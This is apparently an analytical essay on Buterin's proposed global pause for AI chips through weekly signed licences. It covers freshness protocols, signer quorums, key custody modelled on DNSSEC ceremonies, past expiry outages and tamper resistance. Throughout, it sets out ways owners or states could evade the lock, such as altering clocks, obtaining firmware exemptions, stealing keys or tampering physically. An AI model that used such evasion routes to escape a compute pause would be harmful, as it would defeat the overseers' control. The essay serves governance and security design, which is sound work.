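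The chip would reject old data if it had the whole ledger up to today, but it receives only what its owner passes on. *The Forking Way* (2024), a study of systems that combine blockchains with trusted hardware, finds that storing a device's state on the ledger can protect it from old data if the device can always reach the latest state. *Blockchain and Trusted Computing* (2018) notes that earlier work by Kaptchuk and colleagues on secure processors without memory makes the same assumption. During a pause, the owner has a strong reason to keep the latest state from the chip.

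*Ekiden* (2018), a design for running confidential programs on trusted hardware, has a protocol for this situation. It goes as follows, with the chip in the role of the trusted hardware:

1. The chip stores a recent block of the blockchain as a checkpoint, which shows how much work it currently takes to produce a block.
2. It reads a timer, *t*₁, and issues a random nonce.
3. The owner publishes the nonce on the blockchain and brings back the block that contains it, together with the blocks that follow.
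4. The chip reads the timer again, *t*₂, and accepts the proof only if *t*₂ − *t*₁ < *n* × *τ* × *ε*.

Here *n* is the number of blocks that confirm the entry, *τ* is the normal time between blocks, and *ε* is an allowance for blocks that happen to arrive slowly. The time limit is needed because an owner could forge a stretch of blockchain, but only slowly. In *Ekiden*'s example, the attacker controls a quarter of the network's computing power, *n* is 80 and *ε* is 1.6. Forging a proof would then take an expected 2¹¹² hashes, about 550 billion times the work of one Bitcoin block at the time. The chip would wrongly reject an honest proof about once in 500,000 attempts.

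The protocol could also tell a chip the date, although *Ekiden* doesn't use it for a pause. A block that contains the chip's new random number must be newer than the number, so the chip can take the current week from that block and accept only that week's signature. The stored chip would stay off. The signers would never handle the random number, so they would have no request to refuse. Owners could combine millions of these numbers into one hash, as with the public list, and anybody could publish it. To exclude one chip, the people who maintain the blockchain would have to recognize its number among the others.

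This comes closest to reconciling freshness with equal treatment in a chip without a calendar clock, but it is slow and complicated. At Bitcoin's usual ten minutes per block, 80 blocks take more than 13 hours, and a chip that loses the date in a power cut would have to wait that long to restart. The chip also needs a trustworthy timer, because an owner who slowed the timer to half speed would have twice as long to forge the blocks. Buterin's own network, Ethereum, stopped using this kind of mining in 2022, so a chip relying on Ethereum would have to check the votes of the participants who approve each block. Either circuit would be much larger than Petrie's 9,000-gate signature check, and probably too large to repeat thousands of times across a chip.

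The table compares the options. It assumes that the protective hardware works as intended, except in the first row.

| How the chip establishes that a signature is new | Stored for 52 weeks, then switched on in a pause | Restarted in midweek | Who could refuse one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock that the owner can alter | Runs indefinitely | Runs again at once | Nobody |
| Stored counter, no clock | Runs for 52 weeks | Waits for next week's signature | Nobody |
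| Protected clock | Stays off | Runs again at once | Nobody, unless the battery fails |
| Nonce answered by the signers | Stays off | Runs again after a new request | The signers |
| Signed list of all nonces | Stays off | Waits for the next list | Whoever compiles the list |
| Date from a blockchain | Stays off | Waits for new blocks | The blockchain's maintainers, with difficulty |

A protected clock looks like the best choice for Buterin's purpose. It works with the plain weekly broadcast he describes, and the risk of a dead battery is a smaller problem than a body that can refuse. The blockchain proof would still be useful alongside the clock to prevent secret signatures.

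### How targeting could return

Even with a perfect weekly signature, the rest of the system could treat owners differently. For example, Petrie suggests the good security practice of using different authorization keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who stole one key could unlock only one batch. The signers could then sign for some batches and leave out others, and if a manufacturer sold a whole batch to one customer, the batch key would in effect be that customer's key. Requiring every chip to check the signatures for all the batches would restore equal treatment. It would also make a single stolen key useless to a thief, but losing any one key would stop every chip in the world.

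Firmware offers a more flexible way to exempt chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be required to install an update regularly, for example every three months, or stop working. Whoever signs the updates could send a favoured owner a version that skips the weekly check. The 2024 design for existing chips is especially vulnerable to this because it keeps the regulator's public key in the firmware. The later security blocks have the key wired into the circuit, where no update can change it. That would prevent exemptions by firmware, but it would also prevent anyone from repairing a mistake or replacing a stolen key. A wired-in key wouldn't stop a manufacturer from using firmware to disable one customer's chips, since the lock only adds a condition for running. Buterin mainly wants to prevent exemptions, so this problem is less serious for him.

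The rules could also exempt certain workloads rather than certain chips. Petrie and colleagues discuss letting authorities sign particular workloads as safe, so that a chip could run them without a licence. A widely used medical model might qualify. They warn that individual states could undermine international rules by granting themselves such permissions, and a military would be an obvious beneficiary.

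A government might try to discriminate by keeping the signatures from an enemy, but a plain broadcast is very hard to block. Three ordinary elliptic-curve signatures take up 192 bytes, short enough to fit in two text messages or be read out over the radio. The repairs that use nonces give up part of this advantage, because each chip must also send a number to the outside world and receive an answer to it. A country under an internet blockade could still do this by satellite or by carrying storage drives across the border, but its opponents would have more chances to interfere.

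Finally, a government could order chips without the lock, or with an extra public key whose owner could authorize them without anyone else's signature. No signature scheme can prevent this, because equal treatment applies only to chips that perform the same check. Buterin suggests random inspections, and Petrie proposes taking apart a sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. If 1 percent of chips were exempt, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that inspectors can sample from every chip produced, but an army with its own secret production run would probably hide those chips from them.

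## How many signers must agree

Buterin's proposal requires all three signatures, so any one signer can start a global pause by refusing to sign, and the other two can't end it. If the chips needed only two of the three signatures, a pause would start only when at least two signers refused, and it would end once any two were signing again.

For a quorum of *k* signers out of *n*:

signatures needed to keep the chips running = *k*

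refusals needed to stop them = *n* − *k* + 1

The number of signatures a chip needs to keep running and the number of signers who must refuse in order to stop it always add up to one more than the total number of signers. With three signers, for example, they add up to four. Requiring more signatures therefore makes it harder to run chips during a pause, but also makes it easier to start one.

Requiring all three signatures fits Buterin's demand that at least one signer have no military ties, since that signer could stop the chips alone. If two signatures were enough, the other two signers could keep the chips running without it. Neither rule limits a pause to the one or two years Buterin wants, and if all three must sign, a single signer could prolong it for ten years.

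### Separate keys or one shared key

In a multi-signature scheme, each signer has its own key pair and the chip counts the valid signatures, so anyone can see who signed. Buterin's wording suggests this arrangement.

A threshold signature comes from a single private key that the signers hold in shares. For two of three, the standard method uses a straight line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a* × *x*

In the line *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*, *s* is the private key and *a* is a random number. The three signers each get one share, *f*(1), *f*(2) or *f*(3), which gives them one point on the line. Any number of lines pass through one point, so one share doesn't reveal the key, but two points determine the line. If *s* = 7 and *a* = 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22, and the first two holders could recover the key as 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. Real schemes use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by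 a large prime. A quorum of three needs a curve that takes three points to determine.

Recovering the key every week would leave it whole on some computer, where a thief could copy it. In an article that Coinlive reposted, Buterin mentions multi-party computation, a 40-year-old technique that produces signatures without putting the parts of the key together. In one type of signature, slightly simplified, signing means turning the message into a number *h* and raising it to the power *s*, the key. The first two signers would publish *h*¹² and *h*¹⁷, and anyone could then work out the signature, (*h*¹²)² ÷ *h*¹⁷ = *h*⁷. With the much larger numbers used in practice, nobody could work backwards from the signature to the key.

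The result is no bigger than an ordinary signature. Blockchain Commons' *2025 Tweets* (2025) promote a scheme of this kind called FROST, partly because outsiders can't tell who signed. This protects signers' privacy but would be a drawback in a pause, when the public would want to know which signers had refused.

The shared key has a big advantage for chips with a public key wired into the circuit, because the signers can issue new shares of the same key to a different group, a process called resharing. A new body could then join without any change to the chips. The old shares would still work with each other, however, so enough of the former holders would have to destroy theirs that the rest could not sign.

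Drand, a network that publishes random numbers, has used a shared key since well before Buterin's proposal. The League of Entropy, the consortium that runs drand, lists the internet company Cloudflare, the University of Chile and the Swiss university EPFL among its founders in its launch announcement (2020). Each server computes a part from its share of the key, and the parts combine into one number that anybody can verify. Cloudflare says the original network produced a number every sixty seconds, even with a few servers offline. At that rate the members have to cooperate 10,080 times a week, while Buterin's signers would have to cooperate once a week.

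drand has been reliable. Its *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) describes an attempt to expand from 18 servers to 22, any 12 of which could together produce the numbers. The resharing failed because of a bug, but the existing group kept producing numbers. In June 2026, drand's status page showed 100 percent uptime on the main network over the previous 90 days.

### Missed weeks and stolen keys

Suppose each signer misses 0.1 percent of weeks, which is about one week in 19 years, and that the misses are independent. With *p* = 0.001, the chance that the chips go without a valid quorum in a given week is:

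- three of three: 1 − (1 − *p*)³ ≈ 0.003, or about once in six years
- two of three: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003, or about once in 6,400 years

Requiring two of three signatures is a thousand times more reliable than requiring all three, but a thief then needs only two keys to run chips through a pause. If each key has an independent 1 percent chance of theft, a thief gets all three one time in a million and at least two about one time in 3,400. Breaking the mathematics of the signature would defeat any quorum. The rule for firmware matters too, because if new firmware took fewer signatures than the weekly licence, a thief would try to steal the firmware keys instead. The more flexible design by Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states control the rules.

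Adding signers can reduce both risks together:

| Quorum | Refusals that start a pause | Keys a thief needs | Average time between accidental stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 1 | 3 | 6.4 years |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 6,400 years |
| Four of five | 2 | 4 | 1,900 years |
| Five of seven | 3 | 5 | 550,000 years |

Four of five looks attractive, although it takes away the lone veto.

The longer times in the last column are not believable, because they were calculated as if signers never fail for the same reason. Suppose that one in ten of each signer's misses comes from a problem that affects all the signers at once, such as a faulty software update. A system that needs two of three signers would then fail about once in 187 years rather than once in 6,400. The figure for a system that needs all three would hardly change, at about once in seven years, because one absent signer is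 already enough to stop the chips.

Drand shows how this can happen. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, describes a serious vulnerability that a June 2024 release introduced into the shared software. A member reported it the following February, and the developers issued a fix the next day. Nobody had exploited it on a major installation, but servers belonging to separate organizations had the same vulnerability for eight months.

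*Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes an earlier failure, in which a series of bugs halted three of drand's test networks for about 45 minutes. One of these networks previously had 12 servers and needed any seven of them to run (drand, 2024). In principle it could lose five, but spare servers help little when they all run the same faulty code. Signers for AI chips could reduce this risk by using software from different teams and hardware from different manufacturers, though there would then be more products to check for flaws.

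### Why a signature might not arrive

How the chips could start again depends on why a signature is missing. A signer that refuses can change its mind, but one stopped by a fire or a power cut can sign again only once somebody repairs the damage. Until then, the other signers may not know whether it stopped signing on purpose.

A coerced signer still has its staff and a working key, but someone else decides whether it signs. If all three signatures are required, a government could stop the chips by forcing just one signer to withhold its signature, but it would have to force all three to sign to keep the chips running against the signers' wishes. If two of the three signatures are enough, it would have to coerce two signers for either purpose.

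A lost key is the worst case because it can never produce another signature. Petrie lists the deletion of all authorization keys as an attack that could permanently disable chips. If all three signers must agree, losing just one key has the same effect unless the chips can accept a replacement. If only two of the three must agree, the chips can keep running after one key is lost, but both remaining signers must then sign every week.

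A signer that refuses could publish a signed "pause" message to show that the refusal is deliberate. Operators could then save their work and shut down in an orderly way, and the other signers would know not to send a repair crew. If every signer had to publish either "run" or "pause" each week, a missing message would suggest a problem. Chips could also stop as soon as they received a pause message with enough signatures, rather than running to the end of the week, though an owner who wanted to keep running them could block the message.

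A "pause" message from one of three signers couldn't reliably stop the chips if two "run" signatures were otherwise enough, because the chip's owner would deliver those two and discard the "pause". The chip could require a message from all three signers, but then an accident that silenced any one of them would stop it. The signers could instead promise each other to stop signing whenever one of them publishes "pause". That might work well, but the chip couldn't enforce the promise.

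### Guarding the keys

Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the private key. He also recommends strict physical access controls and several encrypted backups in different places. Each backup makes losing the keys less likely but gives thieves another target, so the key that decrypts the backups also needs protection.

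The closest working example is the root key of DNSSEC, the system that uses signatures to protect the internet's domain names. To look up a web address, a computer usually asks a server called a resolver, and many resolvers check that the answer has a valid signature. They do this by following a chain of keys back to the root key, whose public half is stored in resolvers around the world. IANA, which manages the internet's central registries, keeps the private half in modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. IANA is part of ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names.

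The signatures expire, so this is also a kind of heartbeat. People normally gather four times a year to sign three months of material in a "ceremony" with a published script and a live video stream. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out the safeguards:

- Three of seven outside officers must insert their smartcards to activate a module.
- Backups of the root key are encrypted under another key, and outside representatives hold that key in seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it.
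- Shareholders must prove every year that they still have their shares.
- Backups stay in signed, numbered, tamper-evident bags inside a safe.
- No signature made with the root key may be valid for more than 21 days.

The policy also publishes the PIN for all the smartcards, 11223344, so security evidently depends on who has the cards and who can get into the room.

These officers have less power than Buterin's signers would, because they unlock a device that one organization owns and keeps in its own building. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, says that the design allows staff to operate the key in a disaster without the minimum number of officers. IANA had already drilled open the safe-deposit boxes of two officers who resigned. For a pause, each signer would need its own key in its own facility. Otherwise, the host could replace an officer who refused.

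### A jammed safe and a pandemic

Davies writes that in ten years of ceremonies, staff had solved every problem on the day. Two plans then failed within ten weeks. The first failed on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, when a safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and triggered some of the safe's anti-burglary defences, while the organizers worried that the outside officers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late.

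The delay did no harm because the signatures were for April to June. A signer that left the weekly chip signature until the last day would have no such margin. One late ceremony in the first 40 is a rate of 2.5 percent, 25 times the rate assumed above. If three signers were each late that often, the chips would lack a full set of signatures about once every 14 weeks. The comparison is rough, since weekly signers would presumably have simpler procedures and more practice.

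The pandemic then threatened the April ceremony. Domain Incite reported that without the ceremony, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July. IANA had chosen officers from around the world to make collusion harder, but the pandemic kept them from traveling. Davies calls this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in recovering from such a threat. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to surrogates in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that only seven people would be in the facility, with the officers taking part by video.

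IANA signed nine months of key material for the DNS root and released it three months at a time. In November 2020, IANA's cryptographic key manager announced that the last batch had gone to Verisign, which uses it in the daily signing of the root (Pavez, 2020). IANA signed another nine months of material at the next ceremony, in February 2021 (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremonies*).

Chip signers could do the same, signing 39 weeks in advance and publishing one signature a week. A jammed safe would then not stop the chips, and a signer could still start a pause by holding back the next signature. But a thief who copied the stored signatures of enough signers could run every chip for up to nine months of a pause. Pre-signing also gives the decision to pause to whoever controls the releases. After April 2020, ICANN's staff could release the remaining signatures without going back to the officers, so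 an officer who changed their mind in September could not have withheld one. A chip signer could fix this by requiring several officers to approve each release, remotely if necessary.

### Changing the key

Davies says the root system is designed mainly to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace a key if it detects a break-in. But replacement is slow. The first change of root key, planned for 2017, happened a year late, in October 2018. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that during the delay, the organizers contacted software developers and operators who had not yet adopted the new key.

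For the second change, IANA generated a key in 2023, but had to generate another in April 2024 because it moved to new security modules. The new public key appeared in the root in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically trust a key after seeing it for 30 days. ICANN reported that by July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that send back data had adopted the new key.

The switch took place on 11 October 2026, nearly two and a half years after IANA generated the new key. ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone to plan, though some systems had been affected and it was still assessing the effects, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated complaints, including one from an administrator whose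 older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains. IANA will revoke the old key in January 2027.

The owner of a DNS resolver wants the new key and can install it by hand, but a chip with its keys wired in can't accept a new one. Chips with rewritable keys could accept replacements signed by the old quorum, but a thief with enough old keys could then install new ones and lock out the real signers. If 5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted missed the key change, about a million would stop working.

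The manufacturer could instead wire a spare set of public keys into every chip and keep the private halves in storage until the signers needed them. IANA has considered a standby key for the DNS root. Davies notes that the standby key would have to be kept somewhere else, under different arrangements, so that one disaster couldn't destroy both keys. Spare keys would also give a thief a second set to steal, probably from vaults that people visit less often.

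## Stopping the world's AI chips by accident

Buterin's pause button would do developers little harm in ordinary times only if the chips never stopped by mistake. A heartbeat licence fails closed, meaning that the chip stops whenever its authorization is missing, even if there is no emergency. A signer might miss a week, or a network fault might keep a valid signature from reaching a data centre. The chip might also reject a valid signature because it has the wrong date or a bug in its checking code.

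Some of these faults would stay local. A cut cable stops one site, and a dead clock battery stops one chip. But every chip in the world needs the same global signature, so if the signers fail to produce it, all the chips stop. If the licence runs on calendar time, they stop at the same moment. Today, a company whose cloud provider fails can sometimes move its work to another, but here every provider would be down. A bug in the checking code would be nearly as bad if most chips shared the code.

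Nobody has run AI chips this way. But engineers have built expiry dates into a lot of other equipment, and some of it has stopped working as a result.

### Equipment that expired

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile network. (A certificate is a signed statement that a key is genuine, and it usually has an expiry date.) The software failed, and O2's data services went down. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected 25 million direct customers, according to the regulator Ofcom's report *O2 network outage* (2019). Ericsson had written the certificate permanently into the software without telling O2, so O2's tests didn't cover it. Engineers took about 12 hours to find a fix, then restored service in stages because reconnecting everybody at once could have overloaded the network.

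SoftBank (2018), one of Japan's main carriers, detected the same fault at 1:39 pm local time, nine minutes after the expiry in Britain, in all the Ericsson switches that carried its mobile data. Ericsson told SoftBank that carriers in 11 countries had the same failure. The software had run for nine months without this trouble, and SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version. A locked AI chip would have to block that repair if the older version had a weaker lock, since owners could install that version to escape a pause.

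VMware, which makes software for running many virtual machines on one server, had a similar failure ten years earlier because its developers had mistakenly left a timeout in the finished product. The licence expired when a server's clock reached midnight on 12 August, according to the chief executive's explanation quoted in ESJ's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008). The failure therefore seems to have started in Asia, as eWeek's *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update* notes. eWeek also reported that running virtual machines shut down, but Lowe (2008), in *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2*, understood that they kept running and that customers only lost the ability to start machines or move them between servers. VMware's own notice fits Lowe's account better.

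VMware published emergency patches within about a day, and the complete corrected release came out the next morning. Until then, according to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), customers could set the server's clock back to a date before 12 August, at the risk of breaking databases and mail servers. VMware also said in the notice that it had no "licensing backdoor" to open as an emergency measure. Either remedy would help in an accidental shutdown, but a designer of locked AI chips would have to rule out both, because an owner could also use them to keep chips running during a real pause.

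On 4 May 2019, add-ons for Mozilla's Firefox browser began to stop working for millions of people because a certificate had expired. Add-ons are small programs that do things like block advertisements and manage tabs, and the certificate vouched for nearly all of them. One team at Mozilla knew the certificate was about to expire but thought it didn't matter. According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), the team had reason to believe Firefox ignored the expiry date. Firefox did check it, and nobody had tested what would happen when the date passed. About 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had at least one add-on, according to *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* (Mooney).

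Mozilla began sending out a fix in under nine hours, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours after that. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes what took up that time. The root key was in an offline security module, so an engineer had to drive to it. The first few replacement certificates weren't quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. The fix had to be a signed add-on, but Mozilla had switched off its signing system to limit the damage. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports that over the following weeks the company released eight versions of this add-on and six updates to Firefox, some of them to correct earlier fixes.

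Google's repair was the slowest of the four. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts, which play internet video on a television, began to reject connections as "untrusted". Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, blames a certificate problem. Newer models kept working, according to 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage*. Google began distributing a fix on 13 March, but many owners had already reset their devices to factory settings to try to fix them. They couldn't set the devices up again without an app update, which Google (2025) didn't finish distributing until 20 March.

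Operators of AI chips could make the same mistake. Suppose a new signature doesn't arrive on Monday, but the old one is valid for two more days. If the chips lose their allowance whenever the power goes off, as in Petrie's designs, an engineer who restarts the machines hoping to fix the problem will stop them immediately.

### Faults in the checking code

Engineers could fix all four of these failures by changing the software. But the check in Petrie's security blocks is part of the circuit, so nobody could patch it. If the blocks had a flaw, the signers could only try to find a message that avoided the flaw.

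Careful testing might not find such a flaw before it caused harm. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* explains that a system called Service Control authorizes every request that customers' programs make to Google's cloud service. Google had introduced new code to Service Control one region at a time, a standard precaution. But the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the introduction. On 12 June 2025 somebody entered a policy with blank fields. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the data reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed around the world. GitLab, one of Google's customers, records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review*.

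A failure in a global signature system would spread in the same way. Suppose the designers gave the week number eight bits of memory, which can hold any number up to 255. The chips would work for almost five years, and then every chip with that design would reject the signature for week 256. Using several independent designs would limit the damage. Ericsson said the 2018 fault was in two specific versions of its software, so carriers with other versions escaped it. Several designs would not help if the signature itself were missing, though, and they would give an attacker more places to look for a weakness.

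### Restarting millions of chips at once

Repairing the original fault may not get the chips running again. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had this problem in October 2025 with a system that resembles a heartbeat licence. The system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. A server without a lease can't take on new work, but programs already running on it continue.

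AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a database fault stopped these checks in Northern Virginia late on 19 October, so that leases gradually ran out. Engineers fixed the database at 2:25 am. The lease system then tried to renew all the leases at once, but there were so many servers that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. All the servers had leases by 5:28 am, three hours after the database repair.

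The problem mainly affects schemes in which chips send requests, because with a plain broadcast they only have to read a short public message. If the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted each had 10,000 of Petrie's blocks, they would need 202 billion signatures to restart. An authorizer with just enough capacity to renew every block once a day would take a day to issue them all.

### Time to repair against time to pause

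The obvious remedy is to let each signature last longer than the gap before the next one. Suppose the signers publish a signature every *T* days and each is valid for *V* days from publication. If one fails to appear, the chips continue on the last one, which leaves

time for repair = *V* − *T*

If the signers withhold a signature on purpose, the chips get the same extra time. They keep running for *V* − *T* after the decision if the emergency comes just before the next signature is due, and for the full *V* if it comes just after a signature has gone out.

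| New signature every | Each one valid for | Time for repair | Delay before a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | None | 0 to 7 days |
| 7 days | 9 days | 2 days | 2 to 9 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 7 days | 7 to 14 days |
| 1 day | 3 days | 2 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 1 hour | 49 hours | 2 days | 48 to 49 hours |

Each extra day allowed for repairs always adds a day to the pause's delay, but signing more often shortens the rest of the delay. Buterin's weekly signature, if it lasts exactly a week, allows no time for repairs and could still take seven days to stop the chips. Daily signatures that last three days would allow two days for repairs and stop the chips within three days. But the signers would have to sign seven times as often, and isolated data centres would need more deliveries.

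Two days would have been enough for O2 and for most Firefox users, but not for Chromecast owners. The time is also useful only if somebody notices the fault at the start of it. Everyone could see if the signers hadn't published a signature, but a bug in the chips wouldn't be obvious unless the chips tried each new signature as soon as it arrived, while the old one was still good, and raised an alarm if the check failed.

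IANA also protects the DNS root with expiring signatures, and their validity periods overlap generously. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that each quarter has nine slots of about ten days, and IANA's policy allows a signature to last up to 21 days. This overlap suits the DNS because nobody plans to shut it down at short notice.

### Which remedies weaken the pause

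To protect against network faults, the signers could put the signature on many websites and broadcast it by radio and satellite. The extra routes would not weaken the pause, because none of them can deliver a signature that the signers never made. They would not help if a chip's clock is wrong or its signature check is faulty.

Physical delivery, which Petrie suggests as a last resort, is more awkward. For a plain broadcast, one courier with one small file can serve a whole site. If each security block has its own nonce, a courier serving 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would carry out 16 gigabytes of nonces and bring back 64 gigabytes of signatures. Both fit on an ordinary drive, but if the site lost power during the trip, the blocks would draw new nonces and the signatures would be useless. Licences would also have to last longer than the journey, so a pause would take effect more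 slowly.

The signers can sign in advance without delaying a pause, as long as they keep the finished signatures to themselves. If they give data centres the next four weeks of signatures early, and the chips will accept each signature on its date, the signers can't stop those chips for at least four weeks.

Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would help the public less than it seems. At RAND's 1 percent of normal speed, an AI service could handle about one request in a hundred. That might keep a few urgent services going, but the same 1 percent would also be available during a real pause. A gentler version might run the chips at half speed for two days before dropping them to 1 percent. Everyone would get a clear warning, but in an emergency half the world's locked compute would stay available for those two days.

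The AWS and VMware failures suggest another kind of soft stop, in which programs already running continue and only new ones fail to start. This would make an accident much less disruptive, but it would be nearly useless in the emergency Buterin has in mind, because the dangerous AI would probably already be running.

An emergency override that let chips run without signatures would be worse still, because whoever controlled it could end any pause. Domain names can work without signatures, so when the pandemic threatened the DNS root's signing ceremonies, IANA (2020) was able to consider leaving the root unsigned as a last resort. Domain Incite reproduced a warning that this carried a high risk of widespread outages.

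Rehearsals would help with both an accidental shutdown and a deliberate pause. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on test machines to future dates, which would probably have exposed the week 256 bug years early. The test chips would need guarding, because a chip whose clock anyone can set is effectively unlocked. Each data centre could also withhold the signature from a few racks to practise shutting down and restarting. But local drills wouldn't show what happens when all data centres restart at once, and a worldwide drill would itself cause an outage.

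### What a sudden stop would interrupt

More than a billion people use AI, mostly through services that run in data centres. If the chips stopped, chatbots would stop answering and AI agents would halt in the middle of tasks. Training runs would lose any unsaved work. Ordinary servers would keep running, so e-mail and banking would still work, except where they relied on an AI model for some step.

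Those steps are hard to identify in advance. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* reported that the O2 failure also disrupted London's public transport timetable service and some NHS trusts. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) urges organizations to plan for a shutdown. The article responds to American bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow or stop dangerous systems. A business could prepare to lose one developer's models by arranging to use another's, but that plan would fail if all the chips stopped. The business would then need small models that run on its own laptops, or staff who could still do the work themselves. The engineers trying to repair the fault would need the same backups if they normally wrote code with AI.

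A sudden stop would also affect electricity grids. If each of the 20.2 million chips used one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, they would draw about 20 gigawatts. Licences that expired at the same second would remove much of that demand at once. Chips could instead stop at random times over several hours, with a new random draw each week so that no owner gained a lasting advantage. Firefox did something similar unintentionally. It checked add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so Mozilla could send out a temporary fix before some users had lost anything. Staggering the chips' stops would, however, make a pause take a few hours longer to complete.

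### Extortion

A criminal who could block the signature could demand money to let it through. If all three signers must sign, the criminal would need to disable only one of them, and the expiry date would set the deadline for payment. A longer validity period weakens the threat because the signers have more time to restore the service without paying. Requiring only two of the three signatures also weakens it, because the criminal would have to disable two signers.

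The sums could be large. IT Pro's *O2 outage* reports that O2 planned to seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson for an outage that affected 32 million people, which is very roughly a pound per person. At that rate, a day without AI for a billion people would cost about a billion pounds. The comparison is crude because O2's claim against its supplier didn't measure the public's losses, and many people now depend on AI for their work.

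A signer could also make threats, for example by refusing to sign until it got a concession on trade. Because the signature is global, the chips in the signer's own country would stop too. That gives the signer some reason not to make such threats, but not much if its country has few chips. A company or government that disliked the locks could also cause an outage, make it look like an accident, and use the public anger to campaign against the locks.

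## Running a chip without the signature: tamper resistance

During a pause, some owners will want to keep using their locked chips. They could look for a flaw in the lock, alter the circuit, or forge a signature. Buterin's scheme works only if these attempts fail on most of the world's chips.

Most commercial chip security protects owners from thieves and hackers, or stops a cloud company's customers from reading each other's data. In a pause, however, the owner is the attacker, who can put a chip on a laboratory bench, work on it for months and ruin hundreds of others for practice. Nvidia's H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine, starting from a root of trust, the small part of a chip whose keys and code check everything else. But such features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes. O'Gara and colleagues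 expect security components to become much bigger targets once governments rely on them.

### Three kinds of attacker

Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. A company trying to evade a rule would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence check, which existing techniques can in principle deal with. Physical tampering is riskier for a company because more employees would know about it and could report it. That risk isn't complete protection, though. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on changes that let cars wrongly pass their tests.

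A well-funded covert group could also physically alter some chips. Petrie designed the scattered security blocks mainly to stop a group like this, one with a $1 billion budget, its own hardware experts and a need for secrecy.

A state that holds the chips is the hardest opponent. It has laboratories that can take chips apart and edit their circuits. It may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, and it may have helped to design or manufacture the chips. It could also give up secrecy and put thousands of experts to work. Petrie treats such a state as an ambitious case rather than the main one, while Buterin, whose main worry is militaries, treats it as central.

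### How commercial protections have fared

In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict what customers did with its chips. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, so Nvidia began selling cards that detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. Nvidia said a secure link between the chip, its firmware and its driver software would stop anyone from removing the limit. Within weeks, the company mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on one model. Outsiders later recovered most of the lost speed with software, and by May 2022 a mining company was offering software that restored all of it. Software is easy to copy, so one successful bypass was enough for every owner with an internet connection.

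Trusted execution environments also have a mixed record. These protected areas inside a processor are meant to keep data safe even from the machine's operator, and they can issue signed reports about the software they run. Ansari calls the history of Intel's version, SGX, "cautionary" because researchers kept finding new flaws in it.

In autumn 2025, university researchers in Europe and the United States published three physical attacks on Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. TEE.fail also let the researchers forge evidence that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its protected mode. The manufacturers replied that they didn't design these products to withstand physical attacks. That is reasonable when a cloud company guards its own buildings, but it means the products can't be used unchanged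 to enforce a pause against that company.

The small security modules that banks use to guard their keys have resisted tampering better. A US government standard, FIPS 140, rates them on four levels. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no publicly reported break of any, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Manufacturers reveal little about how the protections work, so it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

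### What "tamper-proof" can mean

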